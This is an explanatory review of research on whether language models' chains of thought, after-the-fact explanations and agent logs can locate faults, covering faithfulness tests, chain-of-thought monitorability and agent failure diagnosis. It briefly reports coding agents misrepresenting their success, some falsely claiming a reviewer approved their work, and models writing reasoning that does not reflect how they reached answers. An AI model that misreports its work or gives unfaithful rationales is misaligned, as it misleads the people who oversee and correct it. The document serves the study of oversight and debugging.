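# Using a language model's stated reasons to find faults without treating them as faithful explanations

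## What a model's stated reasons are, and what would make them faithful

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it a small piece at a time. It can answer a question and write out reasons for the answer. These written reasons are a rationale, whether they come before or after the answer. Developers and auditors read rationales when something has gone wrong, partly because the alternative is to study billions of numbers inside the model. But a model can write a convincing reason that had little to do with its answer.

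Suppose a shop runs a support assistant on such a model. A customer bought a kettle on 3 March and asks on 1 April, 29 days later, whether it can be returned. The shop accepts returns within thirty days and makes no exceptions, so the right answer is yes. The assistant answers no. When the developer finds the conversation and asks the model why, it replies that the kettle came from the spring sale, which the order record does mention, and that sale items can't be returned.

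This reason suggests that the developer could easily fix the problem by adding a line to the assistant's instructions saying that sale items count like any others. But perhaps the model refused because it miscounted the days across the end of the month, and the sale affected only how it worded the refusal. In that case the new line won't fix the problem, and the assistant will also refuse the next customer, who paid full price.

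### How a model produces a rationale

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In one forward pass, it runs all the text so far through its layers and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This procedure produces the "no", the sentence about the sale, and any reasoning that came before either, with no separate mechanism for reasons. Kinds of rationale differ in whether the text comes before or after the answer, and in how training has shaped it.

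A prompted chain of thought is a step-by-step rationale that the model writes before its answer because the prompt asked for one. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put a handful of worked examples in front of each new question, with the steps written out between question and answer. Large models then wrote steps of their own, with no further training, and got many more word problems right. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, write the process as two draws from a model M with input x:

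c ~ M(· | x), then y ~ M(· | x, c)

The model writes the chain c before the answer y, and the chain is part of the input to the answer, so it can affect the answer. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this happens: the model uses its earlier text as external memory, and each extra token adds another forward pass. When Wei and colleagues had the model write its steps after the answer, it did about as well as with no steps. Replacing the steps with rows of dots did not help either, although Pan and colleagues cite later experiments in which meaningless filler did raise scores. Some of the benefit of a chain may therefore come from the extra computation, regardless of the words.

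Reasoning models write such a chain without being asked because they were trained to. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one training method. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave an early version, R1-Zero, a template with one pair of tags around the reasoning and another around the answer, then sampled sixteen outputs for each question. An output earned one reward for a correct answer and another for following the format, and training made outputs that scored above their group's average more likely. Neither reward depended on whether the reasoning was true or even readable, and R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance. A safety reward also scored the reasoning and the answer together. None of these rewards depended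 on whether the text matched the computation it appears to describe.

The developer may not even have the raw trace. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that some providers release a summary instead, which can drop hedges and backtracking and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

The kettle reason is an after-the-fact explanation. The model first gives an answer, y ~ M(· | x), and when somebody asks why, it continues the transcript with an explanation, e ~ M(· | x, y, "why?"). Researchers also collect the answer and explanation in a single response. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a prompt whose output format puts the answer first and one to three sentences of explanation second. Either way, e cannot have influenced y. One shouldn't assume that the model has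 better access to its own earlier computation than an outside reader of the same transcript. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) call the task "self-explanation" but state that the term implies no introspection or privileged access.

However, the order of the text is only a rough guide to whether a model reasoned before settling on its answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that on some tasks a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, could recover the final answer before the chain of thought had begun. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction shifted the answer far more than equally large pushes in unrelated directions. In these cases, the model had settled on its answer before it wrote the chain.

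### Plausible and faithful

Wei and colleagues mainly wanted better answers, but they also listed as an advantage of a chain of thought that it provides "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model". They wrote that it suggests how the model might have arrived at an answer and gives opportunities to debug where the reasoning went wrong, which they later tried with wrong arithmetic answers. They added that fully characterising the computations behind an answer "remains an open question", and much of the debate since then has been about how important that caveat is.

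A model's rationale can serve as a debugging interface, a readable record that people use to locate a fault and choose what to change. A server log is also a debugging interface, but the running code writes the log line by line, and a programmer can look up which instruction printed each line. A rationale comes with no such link between its text and the process that led to the model's answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two easily confused properties of explanations. An explanation is plausible to the degree that people find it convincing, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. The kettle reason is very plausible because many shops exclude sale goods, but that doesn't show whether it reflects how the model reached its output.

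Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation can measure only its plausibility, because anyone able to check the explanation against the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that "explains" each output by highlighting random content words in the input when the output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they trust the right outputs more and do better at their task, even though the highlighting doesn't reflect how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg expect strict faithfulness to be unattainable, because any explanation is an approximation and loses information. They call for degrees of faithfulness instead, perhaps for one model on one task, or for a neighbourhood of similar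 inputs. This suits debugging fairly well, since a developer is usually investigating one fault on one kind of input.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which also surveys 1,000 papers for claims that rely on chains of thought, gives a more detailed definition with four conditions. Most of its examples concern a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, for which a model calculates the hypotenuse (13 cm) and then the perimeter (30 cm).

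- Each step must be causally relevant. If someone can replace "the hypotenuse is 13 cm" with its negation and the model still answers 30, the step was idle.
- The conclusion must causally depend on the reasoning. Suppose the prompt contains a false hint that the sides add up to 32, and the model copies 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint. The written steps are then not what produced the answer.
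- The reasoning must be complete, in that it discloses all the critical causes. A medical recommendation fails this if its rationale leaves out a spurious correlation on which the model relied.
- The reasoning must be sound by the usual standards, such as logic or law. A chain fails this if it computes the hypotenuse as 16 and then, without comment, adds 13.

Barez and colleagues call the four conditions jointly necessary, but they also concede that soundness is not strictly required, because the model can itself reason badly. This concession matters more to a developer than the rule does. If the assistant really did go from "sale item" to "not returnable", a rationale that reports the bad inference is unsound, but it is also exactly what the developer hopes to find. Under their shorter definition, which avoids this problem, an explanation is faithful if it identifies all the causally important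 factors and correctly describes how they relate in guiding the model's decision.

Researchers disagree about whether a rationale that omits something that changed the answer is unfaithful or only incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava argue that it may be only incomplete, because a model's computation is spread over many components and a few sentences must leave most of it out. Barez and colleagues agree that a chain of thought need not mirror every internal step. A developer may not care much about the label, but does care a good deal if the omitted factor is the one that needs fixing.

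*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) distinguishes explanatory faithfulness, whether the text reflects the decision process, from causal faithfulness, whether the prediction depends on the text. The reason in the kettle example came after the refusal, so it cannot be causally faithful. It could still have explanatory faithfulness if the sale did lead to the refusal.

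### Changing one thing and sampling again

To test the kettle reason, the developer first has to turn it into a hypothesis, which is a candidate cause stated precisely enough that an experiment could count against it. For example, "The model is confused about sales" is too vague to test, but "The words 'spring sale' in the order record raise the share of wrong refusals" is precise enough.

The basic experiment then has four steps. Run the model many times on the original prompt and record the behaviour rate, the share of samples in which the behaviour occurs. Make a counterfactual edit, which changes one feature of the input and leaves the rest alone. Run the model as many times on the edited prompt, and compare the rates. If B is the behaviour, x the original prompt and x′ the edited one, the quantity of interest is

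Δ = p(B | x′) − p(B | x)

The repetition is needed because the output is random, so a single changed answer after an edit might have come up without the edit. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) formalizes this by giving the edited prompt a distribution of possible outputs, which anyone without access to the model's code has to estimate by running the model enough times. The reasoning also varies between runs, and *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that one chain of thought is a poor basis for causal claims because it is only one of many the model could have written.

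Karvonen and colleagues showed Google's Gemma-3-27B a script with a function `randomNum(max, min)`, which multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. The call `randomNum(10, 2)` therefore returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 samples, for example by describing it as 2 to 9. When an AI agent investigating the error renamed the parameters to `a` and `b` without changing the arithmetic, the error rate fell to 1 in 30. Further edits showed that other names that suggest a range, such as `upper` and `lower`, also triggered the mistake, while `multiplier` and `offset` suppressed it.

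A drop from 87% to 3% is clear without a statistical test, but smaller drops need one. With thirty samples on each side and rates near one half, the standard error of the difference is about 13 percentage points, so a ten-point shift could easily be noise. Karvonen and colleagues say an edit changed a behaviour only if the rate moved by at least 50 points, and that it had no effect only if the rate moved by 15 or less.

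The edit can also mislead if it changes several variables at once, and Karvonen and colleagues filter out such edits. If the developer deletes the whole line about the spring sale, for example, a discount code and a second date may go with it. A fall in refusals would then fit the miscounted-days explanation equally well. A hypothesis becomes a verified cause when it has held up under interventions, controls and tests of rival hypotheses, and then only within a stated scope. For Gemma, that scope is limited to what in the prompt triggers the error. Karvonen and colleagues say explicitly that such explanations do not describe the model's internal computation or the training data behind the behaviour.

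The procedure works the same way whether the hypothesis came from the model's explanation, a colleague's hunch or a list of everything in the prompt.

### Monitorability

Some uses of a rationale require something weaker than faithfulness. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) treats monitorability as whether an outside monitor can recover one specific property of the model's behaviour from the chain of thought. The property might be that a user's stated opinion changed the answer. If the chain reveals this, it is monitorable for that property even if the rest of it is wrong.

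Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three open models to reason in fewer tokens. They measured faithfulness by simulatability, which is how well an observer who has read the rationale predicts the model's behaviour on related inputs. It fell significantly in 11 of 15 trained versions. Monitorability mostly held up, because the shortened chains still mentioned the influence at a similar rate, except under very heavy compression. The fall in simulatability calls for some caution, since most of it came from models that had become less consistent from sample to sample, and even an honest rationale doesn't let an observer predict random variation.

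Monitorability also depends on who reads the trace. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the reasoning trace, the final answer and the reference answer for a set of security problems, and asked it to grade the analysis. On one model's traces, the jury's grades matched the human labels 42% of the time, while always giving the most common grade would have matched 53% of the time. A human expert with the same inputs agreed moderately well with the original labels, so the jury evidently missed information in the material.

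Debugging requires more from a rationale than monitoring does, but less than a complete account of the computation. A monitor checks for a property chosen in advance, whereas the shop's developer doesn't yet know whether to look at the sale, the dates or something else, and wants to get a candidate cause from the rationale. The questions for debugging are therefore how often, and under what conditions, a reason that may well be unfaithful can lead someone to the real cause of a fault, and what evidence would show that it has.

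## Finding the faulty step in arithmetic answers

Arithmetic word problems are a good place to start because a reader can check each written step without knowing anything about the model. Wei and colleagues did this by hand for LaMDA 137B, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. They read the chains of thought in 50 right and 50 wrong answers to questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

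Nearly all the correct answers had sound steps. Wei and colleagues count two exceptions in the main text but only one in the appendix. In that problem, a third of 36 penguins go swimming, another third go into a cave, and the model must find how many remain. It calculated 12 for each group, skipped the subtraction and answered 12, which happens to be correct. Wei and colleagues think such luck is rare on GSM8K because a free-form number is hard to get right by accident. It is much more likely on yes/no or multiple-choice questions.

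### Sorting wrong answers by their repair

Of the chains of reasoning that led to wrong answers, 46% needed only a small change to become correct. The other 54% would have had to be largely rewritten.

| Fault | Share of the 50 wrong answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator error only | 8% | 3 × 25 × 8 = 300 (it is 600) |
| Symbol mapping error: right words, wrong number in the equation | 16% | Yearly hours as 15 × 30, where 30 is the hourly pay and the year has 50 working weeks |
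| One step missing | 22% | One recipe has 20 instructions and the other 40; the model answers 40 without adding them |
| Major error in understanding or coherence | 54% | Of 110 coins, 30 more are gold than silver; the model answers 30 gold |

Researchers still sort arithmetic errors in much the same way. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) lists six kinds of error: a miscalculation, an invented number, a wrong operator, a valid number in the wrong place, an unnecessary step, and a missing step.

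A label like "calculator error" is a hypothesis about what to fix, and Wei and colleagues tested this one. They ran the equations in the chains through a Python program and carried the corrected results into later equations. LaMDA's score rose from 14.3% to between 17% and 18%. They had reason to expect a larger gain from the hand count, since repairing 8% of the wrong answers would add about seven points. But 8% of 50 is only four answers, and with a sample that small, the true share could be half as large. Reading 50 chains therefore gave only a rough idea of how much the repair would help.

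To see which errors a larger model would fix, the researchers also sorted 45 errors by the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, another Google model, into 20 errors of understanding, 18 missing steps and 7 others. The 540-billion-parameter version fixed a substantial portion of each group. For example, when asked how many six-inch pieces come from four feet of wire, the smaller model multiplied 4 by 6, while the larger one converted the feet to 48 inches and got 8. In a problem about a grocery bill, the smaller model left out the $4 tip and the larger one included it.

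This is weaker evidence about causes than the calculator test because, according to the paper, larger models usually also get more training compute. The larger model also wrote every chain from scratch, so the comparison doesn't isolate the step a reader had marked as faulty.

### Correcting one step and sampling again

Since the model computes each token from the text before it, a wrong subtotal can cause a wrong total. Wei and colleagues found evidence that supports this when they compared steps written before the answer with steps written after it. LaMDA solved 6.5% of GSM8K problems with no steps, 14.3% with steps before the answer and 6.1% with steps after it. The difference was larger when the task was to join the last letters of two names, with scores of 5.8%, 77.5% and 0% in the same order. These averages over many problems show that having steps before the answer helps, but not that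 the model used any particular step in a given chain. Testing that requires changing the step and checking whether the answer changes.

The symbol mapping example in the table can show how to find a faulty step. Jill earns $20 an hour teaching and $30 an hour coaching. She works 50 weeks a year, teaching for 35 hours a week and coaching for 15. LaMDA wrote that she teaches for 50 × 35 = 1,750 hours and coaches for 15 × 30 = 450 hours. It then wrote 20 × 1,750 + 30 × 450 = $36,500.

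The coaching line should read 15 × 50 = 750, which makes the salary $57,500. The last line has a separate error, because even with 450 hours the sum is $48,500. We can't tell from reading alone how much each error matters.

Suppose a developer has a model that writes this chain and can make it continue from edited text. The developer deletes everything after the coaching line, because the later lines may depend on it, and corrects the line to 750. Next comes resampling, which means letting the model continue again, many times, from a chosen point in its text. Thirty continuations from the corrected line and thirty from the original line give two rates to compare. A third set starts from a line with a different wrong value, say 650 hours, which would lead to $54,500 if the model uses it. The results could go several ways:

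- The corrected line mostly leads to $57,500, the original line to $48,500 and the planted one to $54,500. The answer follows the step, so the wrong step was a cause of the wrong answer. The bad sum was a slip that rarely recurs.
- The model copies 750 into the last equation but still gets the sum wrong. It uses the step, and there is a second fault that a calculator would repair.
- The answer stays at $36,500 whatever the line says. The number comes from somewhere else, perhaps from a hint in the prompt that the chain doesn't mention.
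- The answer is usually $57,500 even after a wrong line. The model is working out the hours again from the question, and correcting the line would achieve little.

Even the first result does not show why the model wrote 30 where 50 belonged. One hypothesis is that the 30 came from the hourly pay for coaching. The developer can test this by changing that pay to $40 in the question and resampling from just before the coaching line. If the model now tends to write 15 × 40, the hypothesis has passed a fairly specific test.

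It also matters which wrong step one corrects. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) describes two real traces. In one, the model gives the remainder of 1,024 divided by 33 as 29, when it is 1, and uses the wrong value in later products. One has to correct the remainder before the model reuses it. In the other trace, the model has to say which pairs of statements determine a two-digit number. It shows that two pairs do, then wrongly accepts a third. No later step uses that mistake, and the final choice contradicts the valid results reached earlier, so correcting the conspicuous error about the third pair would not be enough. These judgements about reuse come from reading the traces, though, and resampling could overturn them.

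### Silent corrections

Sometimes a model writes a wrong value and then continues with the right one, without comment. Barez and colleagues give the example of a triangle whose hypotenuse the model calculates as 16 and then adds as 13. They credit the pattern to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025). Someone debugging the triangle calculation would find an arithmetic error that had no effect on the answer.

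Barez and colleagues say that the model detected the mistake internally and corrected it. It may instead have computed or recalled 13 without using the 16, since the lengths of the other two sides are still in the prompt when the model writes the last line.

Arcuschin and colleagues give real cases of right answers that contain a faulty step. In one problem, Raj has eaten 70 bananas and has twice as many left in his basket. OpenAI's GPT-4o called the number in the basket y and wrote y = 2 × y, which is true only if y is zero. Two steps later it wrote y = 2 × 70 = 140, and it went on to reach the right answer. Such cases were rare in the five models they tested, making up at most 0.12% of right answers on GSM8K and between 0.4% and 2.1% on MATH, a harder set.

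The 2026 version of the paper reports this as a negative result. The researchers found silent corrections only on problems the model had probably seen in training. If it had seen them, it may have recalled the right value from memory, and silent corrections could be even rarer on a company's own unpublished problems.

Researchers can produce silent recovery more easily by planting the error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports how models respond after someone alters a step in their reasoning. On a sarcasm-detection task, they openly corrected the alteration 66% of the time. On multistep arithmetic and Boolean expressions, they almost never did, and either followed the altered step or continued the calculation without using it. The lack of an open correction in an arithmetic chain is therefore weak evidence of whether the model used the step.

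*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) found that models recover more often when the error is obvious and when the context gives more evidence for the right answer. Unfaithful recoveries showed the opposite pattern, which suggests that they differ from ordinary corrections in more than the missing comment on the error.

On harder problems, a correct answer is also weaker evidence of sound steps than it was for LaMDA. Arcuschin and colleagues looked at correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. One problem asks for which n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed. It then cited a "careful examination of the constraints" that it had not carried out, and concluded correctly that only n = 1 works. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that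 a chain of thought is better for discounting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones.

### Whether the stated steps carry the answer

Lanham and colleagues turned edits of this kind into a set of general tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut a chain short and made the model answer immediately. If the answer stayed the same, the model hadn't needed the missing steps. They also inserted a mistake and let the model continue, because an answer unaffected by the mistake probably didn't depend on that step. Finally, they paraphrased the chain to test whether the benefit came from its exact wording rather than its meaning. How much the answers changed varied widely between tasks.

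The models in that study are long out of date, but text editing is still the usual method. One weakness is that the edit is visible to the model, so the answer may change simply because the transcript no longer makes sense.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) avoid this in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* by leaving the text alone and changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer for each token. Their problems list facts about invented names, in the form "The r of X is Y", and the model has to follow a chain of two to six facts, stating each intermediate name. For each step, they write a second prompt with one fact changed, so that the step produces a different name and leads to a different, known answer. They record the activations where the model writes the different name and insert them at the same step of the original run. If the final answer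 changes to the one they predicted, the step's content was affecting the answer.

With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the answer switched as predicted for 76.9% of steps. Inserting the same activations at random positions switched it 11.3% of the time. Editing the text of the same steps switched it for 88.2%. The gap between editing text and inserting activations was about 20 points on the shortest problems and 7 on the longest. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much models rely on their stated steps.

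However, part of the gap may come from the method, since even replacing the activations of the original fact in the prompt, which the model needs to answer, switched the answer in only 83% of cases. The method less easily explains the result for the even smaller Qwen3-1.7B, whose rate fell from 68% on two-step problems to 30% on six-step ones. A long chain from a weak model may therefore contain many steps that have little effect on the answer.

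Real mathematics looks worse. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, tested twelve open reasoning models on 7,186 problems from seven kinds of task. They put a plausible but flawed argument at the start of the model's reasoning and let it continue. They then compared the stance of each part of the output, meaning the answer that the part supports, with a run without the planted argument. If o is the normal output and o′ the output after the planted argument, an instance counts as faithful when

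RF(o, o′) = χ(o) · χ(o′) · κ(o, o′) = 1

Here χ is 1 if every part of the output that changes stance identifies what was wrong before, and κ is 1 if the planted argument changed the stance of the reasoning or the answer. Only about half of all instances met these conditions. The share was 28% in mathematics, 24% in code and 70% in legal questions.

Han and colleagues attribute the low scores in mathematics and code to silent corrections. These problems have one right answer, so to reach it a model has to correct the planted error somewhere, and it often does so without mentioning it. A user would probably prefer that to a model that faithfully follows the error to a wrong answer. But it complicates debugging, because the final answer may not depend on a mistake visible in the reasoning, especially in mathematics and code, where mistakes are easiest to see.

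The difference from Qwen3-4B's 77% is less of a contradiction than it seems, because the model could look up invented names only in the prompt, whereas it can often redo a sum or recall its answer. The planted arguments also came from another model, OpenAI's o3, so they test how a model handles another model's reasoning as well as whether it relies on its own.

Training also seems to affect faithfulness. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. In two model families, adding reinforcement learning after this step lowered the share of faithful instances, from about 60% to 46% in one and from 61% to 51% in the other. Accuracy did not predict faithfulness after the researchers adjusted for differences between models and tasks.

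### When the answer is readable before the steps

If a model has settled on an answer before it writes a faulty step, correcting the step may not change the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to find out when two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, settle on an answer. At many points in each chain of thought, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways: they applied a probe to the activations, used a prompt to force the model to answer immediately, and had a separate language model read the text so far and identify which answer, if any, the text had reached.

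On MMLU, whose multiple-choice questions mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were often correct from the start, long before the reader of the text could tell. Asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in the final choice had been above 90% since before the first word. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together, especially for DeepSeek-R1. On these questions, the models seem to have relied heavily on the written reasoning to reach their answers.

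The probe shows that the answer can be read from the activations, but this doesn't by itself prove that the model would keep that answer. The forced answers show what the model does when it has to answer at that point. Neither method transfers directly to a word problem, whose answer could be any number rather than one of four letters. Still, the difference between the two sets suggests that reading the steps is more likely to help on problems the model can't answer at once. A developer can check for this by forcing an answer before the first step, which takes little compute.

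Boppana and colleagues also counted how often DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation on MMLU. These events were about twice as common per step in chains where the probe was not highly confident throughout. They are therefore reasonable places to look for a step that mattered, although they didn't reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction.

### Faulty explanations as a warning sign

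A defect in a rationale can also be useful when it didn't cause the wrong answer. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, showed this with early models, mainly OpenAI's InstructGPT. They used three sets of questions about short texts, with 250 test examples each:

- SYNTH consists of artificial puzzles. Given that Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle, the model has to say who hangs out with a student.
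- AdvHotpot asks questions that require combining two paragraphs, and adds two misleading ones.
- E-SNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

They checked whether each explanation was consistent, meaning that it supported the model's answer, and whether it was factual, meaning that it agreed with the text provided. One AdvHotpot explanation says that a manga series has 64 chapters when the text says 24. It is consistent, since the model answered 64, but it isn't factual.

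When InstructGPT answered the SYNTH puzzles first and explained afterwards, 95% of its explanations were consistent with its answers, but only 52% were factual. A reader who checked only for consistency would have accepted nearly all of them. But in 90% of cases, a factual explanation came with a right answer or a non-factual one with a wrong answer. The explanations came after the answers, so their errors couldn't have caused the wrong answers.

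On SYNTH, Ye and Durrett checked each explanation automatically by looking for its sentences in the puzzle. They then took the first of the model's five most probable answers that had a factual explanation, which raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%.

The other two sets needed an approximation. They scored an explanation by the share of its words that also appear in the source text, and for AdvHotpot they used the score of the worst-matching sentence. A small model then combined this score v with the language model's original probabilities p:

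p̂ = softmax(W[p; v] + b)

The softmax function turns the results into probabilities that add up to one. W and b are a few weights fitted on labelled examples, at most 128 for E-SNLI and 64 for AdvHotpot.

On E-SNLI, accuracy rose from 56.8% with ordinary prompting to 68.5%. Asking for explanations brought it to 59.4%, and adjusting the probabilities without the score v brought it to 65.4%. Checking the explanations with v therefore added about three of the 11.7 points gained, and it added nothing when there were only 32 labelled examples.

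On AdvHotpot, the aim was to identify which questions to leave unanswered. The measure was average accuracy as the model answers a growing share of the questions, starting with those where it is most confident. It rose from 59.6 with ordinary prompting to 64.4 with explanations and 68.8 with the score. But word overlap is a crude check. The manga explanation would do well on it because nearly all of its words are in the source, including the 64, which appears in a sentence about a different series.

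## Finding out from its log why an agent failed

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a payment system. It leaves a much longer record than a few lines of arithmetic. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this record a transcript, and its *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* lists the contents: the task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls, and the tools' outputs.

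Developers debug from these logs because a failed agent often leaves no other evidence. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) deals with runs that finish without a crash or an error message but still get the task wrong. A pass rate shows only how often that happens. It can also mislead because a bug in the test may stop an agent from solving a task it could otherwise solve, as AISI points out.

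An agent's log records its tool calls and their outputs, so a developer can look up whether the agent opened a file and what came back. The log also contains the agent's plans and reasons, but these are rationales, and the log is proof only that the model wrote them. Suppose an agent writes that it is leaving a website because the page is out of date. A developer can confirm from the log that the agent left, and perhaps that the page was old, but not that this was why it left.

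Models also make claims about events, such as "all tests pass", and a developer should check these against the tool outputs. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the research lab Transluce, reports that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. Some falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

### Naming the agent and the step

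Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, tests how well a model can diagnose a failure from the log alone. It has 184 failed runs by teams of agents, 126 by teams an algorithm assembled and 58 by hand-built teams. For each run, human annotators named the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest one where a correct action would have led to success. The annotators only read the logs, and nobody replaced the action to see whether the run would then succeed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object to labels of this kind in general, because someone reading a finished transcript can't tell a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it.

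Ma and colleagues repeated the test with better prompts. These are the percentages of runs in which the model's choice matched the label, when it also saw the correct answer to the task:

| Method | Agent, hand-built | Step, hand-built | Agent, algorithm-built | Step, algorithm-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Original 2025 result | 55.2 | 5.3 | 54.3 | 12.5 |
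| GPT-4o, numbered steps | 52.3 | 20.7 | 58.7 | 40.5 |
| GPT-5, numbered steps and the annotators' guidelines | 59.2 | 23.6 | 62.4 | 45.8 |

The original result for steps was worse than chance on the algorithm-built teams. One trivial cause was that, in about a fifth of those runs, the model named a step number higher than any in the log. Numbering the steps fixed this.

Newer models show little sign of progress since GPT-5. In *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 named the labelled step in 45% of the 126 algorithm-built runs, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50%. The set-up differed from that of Ma and colleagues, so the scores aren't strictly comparable with theirs.

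The labels may be part of the problem. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the hand-built cases and found the label doubtful in 14. Some runs had tried several strategies, each with its own mistake. In others, one agent gave a bad instruction and another carried it out badly, or the labelled step contained no clear error. A model can hardly be expected to find a single decisive step when a run doesn't have one. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the 15 clearer cases and 7% of the doubtful ones, though these samples are small and the reviewers were also arguing for a different method.

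A high score can be just as hard to interpret. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that always naming the last step was right 88% of the time on one set of airline tasks and 96% on one set of retail tasks. *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 successor to Who&When, has 12,326 runs, each made by replaying a successful run exactly up to some point and then injecting one failure. Its labels are more reliable because the decisive step is known, though injected failures may not resemble the ones agents produce by themselves.

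### Testing a diagnosis by replay

DoVer, short for "do then verify", treats the diagnosis as a hypothesis and tests it. Ma and colleagues tried it mainly on Magentic-One, a team in which an agent called the Orchestrator writes a plan and gives instructions to others, such as WebSurfer, which browses the web. The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model cuts the log wherever the Orchestrator made a new plan. Each piece, called a trial, contains one plan and the attempt to carry it out.
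2. For each failed trial, the model names the agent and step at fault and gives a reason.
3. The model rewrites the Orchestrator's plan or instruction at that point. It sees the diagnosis, the faulty step and the two steps before it. It also sees the correct answer to the task, with an instruction not to reveal it.
4. The software loads a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of what the team needs to resume from that point, including earlier messages and browsing history. It inserts the edited message and lets the agents continue. Everything before the edit stays as it was. Ma and colleagues did this three times for each edit.
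5. GPT-5 compares the old and new runs. It judges whether the agents followed the edit and how many milestones they reached, out of at most five taken from a human solution.

In one task, the team had to find a NASA astronomy picture from the first week of August 2015, identify the city in it, and use that city to find the architects of a Chicago landmark. WebSurfer scrolled through the picture archive and kept missing the right dates. DoVer attributed the failure to the scrolling and replaced the instruction with one to search the archive for those dates and look for "city lights" or "horizon". The team then identified the city as Marquette, which led it to the Marquette Building and the right answer, Holabird.

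A hypothesis counted as validated if at least two of the three replays succeeded. If fewer succeeded but the agents followed the edit in at least two, the hypothesis was partially validated if those runs advanced by about one milestone and refuted if they did not. All other cases were inconclusive.

| Tasks | Failed tasks | Edited trials | Replays that succeeded | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
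|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 26 | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA (questions for AI assistants), from Who&When | 26 | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, other easy questions | 26 | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus (school maths, a different team) | 214 | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

The success rates are shares of replays, not of failed tasks. The share of tasks rescued could be higher, because a task often had several trials and one good repair would rescue it.

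Across the three sets with verdicts, 123 of 234 hypotheses (53%) remained undecided. Often the agents couldn't do what the edit required. In one case, DoVer told WebSurfer to jump to the bottom of an article, but WebSurfer had no tool for that and scrolled down only one page. Ma and colleagues then added a tool for scrolling to the bottom and improved the handling of PDF files. With these changes, DoVer's edits solved this task and two others.

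One refuted hypothesis was that WebSurfer had failed to find a data file. DoVer told WebSurfer to open the file, and it did, but the run failed again. The original log already showed that WebSurfer had opened that file, so anyone who checked it could have rejected the diagnosis without a replay. Other refutations are less certain, because an edit can target the right step but fix it badly, or a later mistake can make the run fail even after a good edit.

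### When the fault is in the environment

The missing scrolling tool was a fault in the agent's equipment. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a similar fault with Docent, Transluce's system for analysing agent transcripts. They used it on runs of GPT-4o on InterCode, a benchmark in which agents solve tasks by running code. In the transcripts, the agent called software packages that were not installed in the test environment.

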